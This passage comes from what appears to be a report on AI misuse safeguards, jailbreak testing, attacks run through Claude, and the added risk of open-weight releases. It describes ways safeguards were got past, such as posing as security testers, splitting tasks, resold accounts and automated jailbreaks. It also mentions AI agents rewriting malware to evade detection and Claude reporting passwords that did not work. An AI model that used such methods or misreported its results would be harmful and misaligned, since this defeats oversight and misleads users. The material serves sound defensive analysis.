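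Bengio and colleagues call this stacking of imperfect safeguards defence in depth. It helps less when the layers fail on the same requests, and competent attackers look for requests that get past every layer. If refusals miss 10% of attacks and a filter also misses 10%, together they miss 1% when their failures are unrelated, but 10% when they miss the same attacks.

### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems over two years. AISI found universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. It measures protection by how long its experts take to find one.

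The effort needed to bypass safeguards rose sharply in some cases. For one model, an expert took ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse using a publicly known method. For another leading model released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. Safeguards against other misuse improved more slowly. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's attack team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that bypassing safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put the most work into biology, which may also be easier to defend because fewer ordinary customers need the blocked information.

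The table adds two tests from 2026. The Decoder reported AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably.

| Tester | Model | Harmful requests | Effort for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2024–2025 | A leading model, unnamed | Biology | 10 minutes |
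| AISI, 2024–2025 | Another, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemistry, biology or hacking | Under $300 for each model |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemistry, biology or hacking | None found below an estimated $14,000 |

The results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict with other evidence. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks before release, which may be why FAR.AI found none. But AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones, and FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost. A government or a successful criminal gang could easily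 spend more. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A bypass that an expert finds in seven hours may take an amateur weeks to find, or the amateur may never find one. An amateur can copy a published method, but only until the provider blocks it. Searching for a new one also leaves traces. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes AISI's team sending one model thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. AISI works with the companies and presumably doesn't risk losing its accounts, but an ordinary customer who did the same would produce the kind of traffic that monitoring should catch.

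These tests are evidence against simply ranking hosted models above open-weight ones. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but AISI also found that breaking an open-weight model took about as long as breaking a poorly defended hosted model. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. Hosting makes strong safeguards possible, but some providers have taken much less advantage of this than others.

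### What filters add and what they cost

The most detailed public results on filters come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It works in two stages. As Claude writes, it calculates large sets of internal numbers, called activations. A small program known as a linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe costs almost nothing to run because Claude has already done most of the calculation. It averages its scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

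final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so in tests the combination missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack this system and three earlier designs. They had to find a jailbreak that would get answers to eight questions about such weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

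| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Live requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in cost makes a provider more likely to run the filter on all its traffic. The gain in protection is less certain. At the first system's rate, the attackers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but even at the first system's rate, they would find one or none about one time in nine by chance.

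In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody in the programme found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. That is encouraging, but the programme's attackers also failed to find such a method for the two-stage system without a probe, and outside experts later found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

A successful jailbreak can make a model less useful by reducing its accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. Providers cannot rely on this loss of accuracy, because AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a model without safeguards.

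The final system flagged 0.05% of live requests in a month-long background trial, or one in 2,000. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. Both figures include requests that deserved refusal, so the rates of false refusals were lower. But false refusals affect some users more than others. A toxicologist could run into the filter every day, while a novelist may never encounter it, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The low rate also depends on the filter's narrow scope. Fable 5's launch filters, which were broader, obstructed far more legitimate work.

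### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations, and attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

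People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

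Most of the layers of safeguards failed at first. The hackers had working accounts and got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Each task also looked legitimate when viewed alone. The sustained activity eventually led to their detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human team could have typed.

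Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its filters for detecting hacking. Anthropic did not publish the date the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

The safeguards failed for the organisations that lost data. But Anthropic's central records let it connect attacks on different victims and warn organisations that might not have known about them. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each victim would have had to find the intrusion itself or hear about it from another investigator. The group could still hack after losing its accounts, because it relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, which it could have connected to another model.

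### Abuse found since then

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

The improved filters did not keep out state-linked hackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it escaped detection. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic disrupted the activity, but again only after people had suffered harm.

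The biology filters worked better. A researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help detect a dangerous strain or create one. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not allege that the researcher meant harm. Still, the researcher was in a country where Claude is not offered, and exchanged thousands of messages with it before Anthropic discovered the account.

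In two other cases, Claude helped researchers redesign toxins and venoms. The filter mostly did not stop this work because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. The work might lead to painkillers or to new poisons, and the researchers' wording did not show which. Anthropic concluded that no filter could allow all the good uses and block all the bad ones, and that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to vetted users.

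Filters can also miss fraud when the deception lies outside the conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app and didn't reveal that it was telling customers they were talking to real people.

### Resold access and stolen weights

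Resellers weaken nearly every layer of protection. A reseller opens many accounts, often with false identities or stolen cards, and passes other people's requests through them. Identity checks then apply to the reseller, and the monitored traffic mixes requests from unrelated customers. One such reseller served more than a dozen people, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour.

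An organised reseller can get around account bans quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic closed accounts connected to a platform that served virologists in unsupported countries, but the operator was back within days. Its software then sent more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Some of the platform's traffic also went through services with zero data retention, so the agreements that keep a hospital's records private can also hide abuse.

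Attackers also steal access from paying customers. One member of a criminal group stole an API key, the password that lets software use a model, from a victim's systems and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it first has to notice unusual activity on a legitimate customer's account.

Theft of a proprietary model's weights would be far worse than misuse through the provider's service, because the provider could not cut off the thief's access and the thief could alter the model like any open-weight model. Unlike an open release, a theft would not give defenders a copy to study, and if it went unnoticed, they would not know to prepare.

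OpenAI has tightened security around Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the weights and has added access controls and stricter isolation. The size of the weights also helps a little, because sending out a file as large as Kimi K3's at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. A provider that monitors outgoing traffic would have a chance to stop the transfer. Outsiders cannot test a data centre's security by sending requests to the model, as they can with a filter.

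A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, and the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's answers this way in 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, using thousands of fraudulent accounts and switching to a second set when Anthropic banned the first.

### Relying on the provider's own account

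Most of what the public knows about abuse of Claude comes from Anthropic. The company says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, so they are not a representative sample. Ban counts also rise when a provider gets better at finding abuse, so they do not show how much abuse there is.

Anthropic has reasons to publicise its vigilance and its Chinese competitors' misconduct. But it also reported failures it could have left out, such as the reseller's return within days, which makes its account more believable. Providers that publish nothing may have less abuse or may be looking less hard for it.

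Independent tests help, though testers depend on the companies for access. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several changes, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so a customer choosing that model had to rely on OpenAI's own assurances.

### Robustness and reliability

A model can resist misuse well and still give wrong answers. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully automated attacks, but the same fault could harm patients if the model were used in a hospital.

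More capable models are not reliably more robust to attacks. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how often attacks on them succeeded, and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model with a high score on one measure will have a high score on the other.

One kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, does threaten honest users directly. An attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping that a model reading it will obey them. A referral letter, for example, could contain hidden text telling a hospital's model to leave something out. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks in its own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once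 about 32% of the time at the lower resistance rate and 2% at the higher one. Real attackers learn from their failures, so both figures are probably too low.

None of these defences would catch an ordinary mistake. A filter for weapons or hacking content, for example, would not block a patient summary that leaves out an allergy.

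## How much risk an open release adds

A criminal who cannot download a capable model can jailbreak a hosted one, buy stolen access to one, use older software or pay someone with the skill. Some of the harm people do with an open-weight model would therefore have happened without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

How much risk an open release adds depends on what the release is compared with. A model that looks alarming compared with a search engine may add almost no risk if an equally capable one is already on Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a hosted release would have been safe, because safeguards on hosted models fail too.

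### Six steps, applied to a browser attack

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk an open release adds, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. An assessor names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024 they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A study might show, for example, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether Wikipedia does too.

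A recent experiment on the Firefox browser shows how the steps work. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the repair for a security flaw can appear in the published code before users receive the new version. This interval is called the patch gap. An attacker who reads the repair can work out what the flaw was and use it against anyone still running the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI had an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, try to do this.

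The threat is an unsophisticated hacker with limited money who wants to steal files and saved passwords from Firefox users. He sets up a web page that takes data from anyone who opens it in Firefox, even if they don't click on anything.

Some of this risk existed before GLM-5.3. Skilled attackers could already exploit patch gaps, though it took them a long time, and some closed models could too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic gave that model only to vetted defenders, but it found that its public models could also build some exploits when their safeguards were turned off.

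Firefox's existing defences are frequent updates, now weekly, and protections inside the browser. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but the protections kept it from the target file. For the most recent versions of Firefox, it had to combine the flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one.

The evidence that an open release adds risk is strong in one area, cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other host stopped them, though a hosted model might have done so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber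 capabilities*, report Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports the finding.

To measure the marginal risk, someone would have to give the same task to an older open-weight model and to a jailbroken hosted one. If either succeeded at a similar price, the release of GLM-5.3 added little risk. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also points out that finding the exploit is only one of several stages in the crime, and that the hacker still has to plant the website.

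Defending against this attack looks fairly easy. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the public release faster, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

The main uncertainty is how many criminals could repeat the work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic test environment, so the cost is $1,000 only for someone who already has a working set-up. It spent about the same on Google Chrome and failed, though better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

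On this evidence, GLM-5.3 added a real risk for Firefox users, and Mozilla can remove a good part of it by changing its release procedures. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from a related threat, automated searches for software flaws, to be low, and knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with open models. But they said this depended on assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking again with every large jump in model ability, so an assessment of marginal risk goes out of date quickly.

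The method also has limits that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only known kinds of risk. It does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. A larger marginal risk may be worth taking for a model that many hospitals could use than for one that nobody needs.

### How far open models trail on hacking

Hacking has the best measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI published its first estimate of that gap in July 2026, based on two kinds of test.

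The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security training, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten years. Each model got five attempts per task.

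The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses that the model has to find and exploit in sequence. The main one, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts after the intruder has gained some access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

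Others have made similar estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined hacking score. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updated the July study in December with three new ranges.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
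|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, combined score | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
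| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

AISI summarised its July results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

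GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The difference matters because a criminal with some hacking skill could help the model past one hard step, but would have to supervise a model that keeps losing track of the plan.

The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

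AISI lists several reasons for caution. The ranges had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. The results cover only hacking. In July, nobody knew whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

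Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so. AISI's new ranges have stronger defences than The Last Ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one of them, called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, the difference is too small to show that either model is better. AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If failed attempts cost as much, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per successful attack.

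Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has no deliberately planted route in. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards disabled. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, one could do the same in the first half of 2027.

Risk can still grow when the gap between open and closed models stays the same, because the models anyone can download keep improving. The gap is more useful as a measure of how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable patient database. If it starts when people first learn that a closed model could break in, and an open model can do the same five months later, the hospital is exposed to attacks using the open model for four months.

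### Kimi K3 and the right comparison

The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. A model is given a flaw and has to build an attack from it in steps. It might first crash the program, then read and change the program's memory, then control what the program does next. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The benchmark measures progress through these steps, so a model can score fairly well without reaching the final one.

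| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76.2% comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Both that headline and the assessment stress how far K3 trailed the American models. This is right about ability but can mislead about the risk K3 added, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, while customers use them with the safeguards on.

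The testers had good reason to do this, since refusals would have hidden what each model could do. But the last column therefore shows what an attacker could get from an American model after defeating every filter. The assessment doesn't report results for the same models with their filters on, which is what most attackers would face.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filters on a hosted model stop a typical criminal at step 5. Kimi K3 would then take the criminal 12 steps further, even though the hosted model is much better at hacking. A skilled group that can jailbreak the hosted model, or steal a vetted customer's account, would gain little from K3. The risk the release adds therefore depends on how many attackers are in each group. AISI's experts got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, but probably few criminals could.

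Attackers who rely on downloaded models could already get GLM-5.2, so the risk from Kimi K3 should be judged by what it adds to that model. It added 8 points on ExploitBench, six steps on the network and one complete attack in ten attempts. This was a moderate increase in ability, and the complete attack probably mattered most. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. But one success in ten is a very rough measure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

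The assessment was preliminary in other ways. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. They also based their overall rating of K3's hacking ability only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern one piece of software.

### Small steps that add up

Judging each release by the risk it adds can miss how small increases accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that they can add up to a large increase even if the marginal risk of every release looks acceptable.

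Take some invented numbers. The chance of a certain kind of disaster is 1% a year, and each new open-weight model raises whatever the risk then is by a twentieth. After the first release it is 1.05%, an increase that hardly anyone would think worth a ban. After twenty releases it is

1% × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7%

Each assessor compared the new model with a world that already had the previous releases in it, so none made an obvious mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% at the original rate and about 24% at the new one.

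Hacking scores have climbed in the same way, but in larger steps. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June 2026 and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. The last two figures come from the developer and may not be strictly comparable with the institutes' results. Still, an assessment of Kimi K3 alone would have shown a rise of 8 points, while the best score for a downloadable model rose about 30 points in two months.

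Using two baselines partly solves this problem, one that moves with each release and one fixed at a date, such as January 2026. The moving baseline is for measuring what a single developer's decision changes, and the fixed one is for measuring how much the danger has grown since that date, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defence. The calculation above also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by about a twentieth between releases, the risk stays close to 1%.

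The usual reply to the objection is that a restriction reduces risk only if it changes what attackers can get. If one company withholds a model while a rival publishes an equally good one, attackers can download the rival's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, applies this argument to countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would leave them available to criminals everywhere. Hedlin wants the United States to fund safer open models instead. A commentator at Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on securing their systems.

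This reply is convincing about a model that only matches what is already public, and about a ban in one country, but it is much weaker for the first open model at a new level of capability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, no other open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so withholding the weights would have changed what attackers could get, at least until another developer caught up. The reply also becomes circular if every developer uses it, because each would justify its own release by predicting that another developer will soon release a similar model, and their releases would make that prediction true.

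Delaying attackers' access to a model's abilities is useful even if the delay is temporary, provided that defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities five months later. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have begun searching the same software at the same time as its owners. The head start helped only to the extent that the owners fixed those flaws within the five months.

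### Attack and defence

An open release gives the same model to defenders, so the extra harm that attackers can do is only half of the calculation.

In computer security, defenders can see their own code, settings and logs, while an intruder has to guess at them, and defenders can repair the flaws they find. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, and pointed to early uses such as extending an automated testing tool for open-source software and explaining what a suspicious file does. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium or high severity.

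Open weights add to these advantages in two ways. A bank can search its own code for flaws without showing the code or the flaws to an outside company, and no provider's filter will stop the search. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings. AISI says some of its safety research depends on access to weights, which makes open models useful for learning how to control closed ones.

Attackers also have advantages. They need only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. A defender also has to test each repair and get it onto millions of machines, and Epoch AI's experiment showed that publishing the repair can help an attacker. A small charity with no security staff gains nothing from a free model that could find its weaknesses, because nobody there will run it.

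Some writers think current policy makes the imbalance worse. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models removed the main obstacles for attackers just as defenders were denied the strongest closed model. He predicts a black market in hosted access to open models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Some defenders had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme, so his complaint applies mainly to the many organisations left out.

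Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued the other side. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some commentators predicted severe consequences if criminals got such a model, and one whom he quotes said "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert checked this prediction against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence of a change. He concluded that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without creating a new kind.

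Many critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in what some called "Black October". Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult period ahead. The British warning about AI-driven intrusions in November described faster and cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses, which is closer to Lambert's account than to the predictions of disaster. But a few months is a short test, and K3.1 Pro is stronger than the model he was writing about.

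Models that can carry out cyberattacks are also still unreliable. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That would be a serious fault for an intruder who needs to avoid detection on a live network, but it might not matter to one who attacks thousands of small companies indiscriminately.

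Nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Ament and colleagues make no claim about it despite their striking result, and Bengio and colleagues call the balance uncertain. In security, at least, attackers and defenders use much the same skills, and a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it.

### Why the answer differs by field

Other fields lack that symmetry. Kapoor and colleagues, who had reached the opposite conclusion about software flaws, found that open image generators add a considerable risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. People have long made such images with Photoshop, and in 2020 researchers reported that a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open generators still added to the risk because someone can tailor a generator to a particular person and share the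 tailored version with people who have no technical skill.

The victim cannot use the same model to protect herself, as someone defending software can by finding and repairing flaws, and taking an image down does not help with the people who have already seen it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, but that websites could and should remove versions tailored to making such images, along with the images themselves. An assessor who assumed from the hacking example that open models help both sides about equally would badly misjudge this case.

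Biology is harder to judge. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies are now very old, and OpenAI's later tests of gpt-oss in biology gave mixed results.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. His argument is based on how attack and defence work rather than on measurements, and he says that testing should settle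 the question.

The difference in speed is still hard to dismiss. Mozilla can send its users a fix within days. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and administered, and an AI model that designs a good candidate in an afternoon shortens only the first step. A terrorist would also face slow practical work, but would have to succeed only once.

| Field | Risk without open models | What open models add | How defenders can respond |
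|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | High: skilled criminals and free hacking tools | Cheaper attacks by less skilled people, without a provider watching | Use the same models to find flaws, then repair them within days or weeks |
| Sexual images of real people | High: photo editing and older image tools | Images of a chosen person, made at home without skill | Remove images and tailored models, usually after some harm |
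| Biological weapons | Low in most years, but potentially catastrophic | Uncertain: advice helps only those who can do the laboratory work | Screen orders for dangerous DNA; vaccines take much longer |

The table also shows why a single number cannot describe a model's marginal risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro might add a lot to the risk of attacks on small companies, nothing to the risk of abusive images because it does not generate images, and an unknown amount to the risk in biology. A developer who reports only the first leaves out biology, where a mistake would do the most harm.

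In biology, the most useful defences may be those that don't depend on how a model is released. Bengio and colleagues list screening by companies that make DNA to order, checks on customers, early detection of outbreaks, and stockpiles of medicines. A DNA company that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the advice came from an open model, a hosted one or a textbook. But there is little concrete evidence on how well these measures would work against attackers helped by AI.

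## Safeguards that remain after release

A developer that wants its safeguards to last after release has to put most of them in place before the first download. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to make the safeguards hard to remove, or withhold part of the model. It can also expand access gradually and mark the weights so that investigators can recognise a copy.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

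The earliest measure is to filter the training data, using software to find and remove documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. Someone who strips out a filtered model's refusals still has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They filtered the data to limit what the models learned about subjects that matter to both vaccine laboratories and weapons programmes, such as the genetic modification of viruses.

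The team filtered the documents in two stages because checking hundreds of millions of them with a language model would have taken too much computation. First, a program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained none of these words and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then estimated whether each remaining document contained dangerous biology or merely mentioned a listed word. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team left out the classifier and discarded every document that failed the word check.

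To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues started with the multiple-choice biology questions that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so O'Brien's team dropped the ones that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

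The team then attacked its own models and compared filtering with a safeguard called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble the numbers it computes internally when the text concerns a dangerous subject, and to leave them unchanged otherwise. In the table, a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
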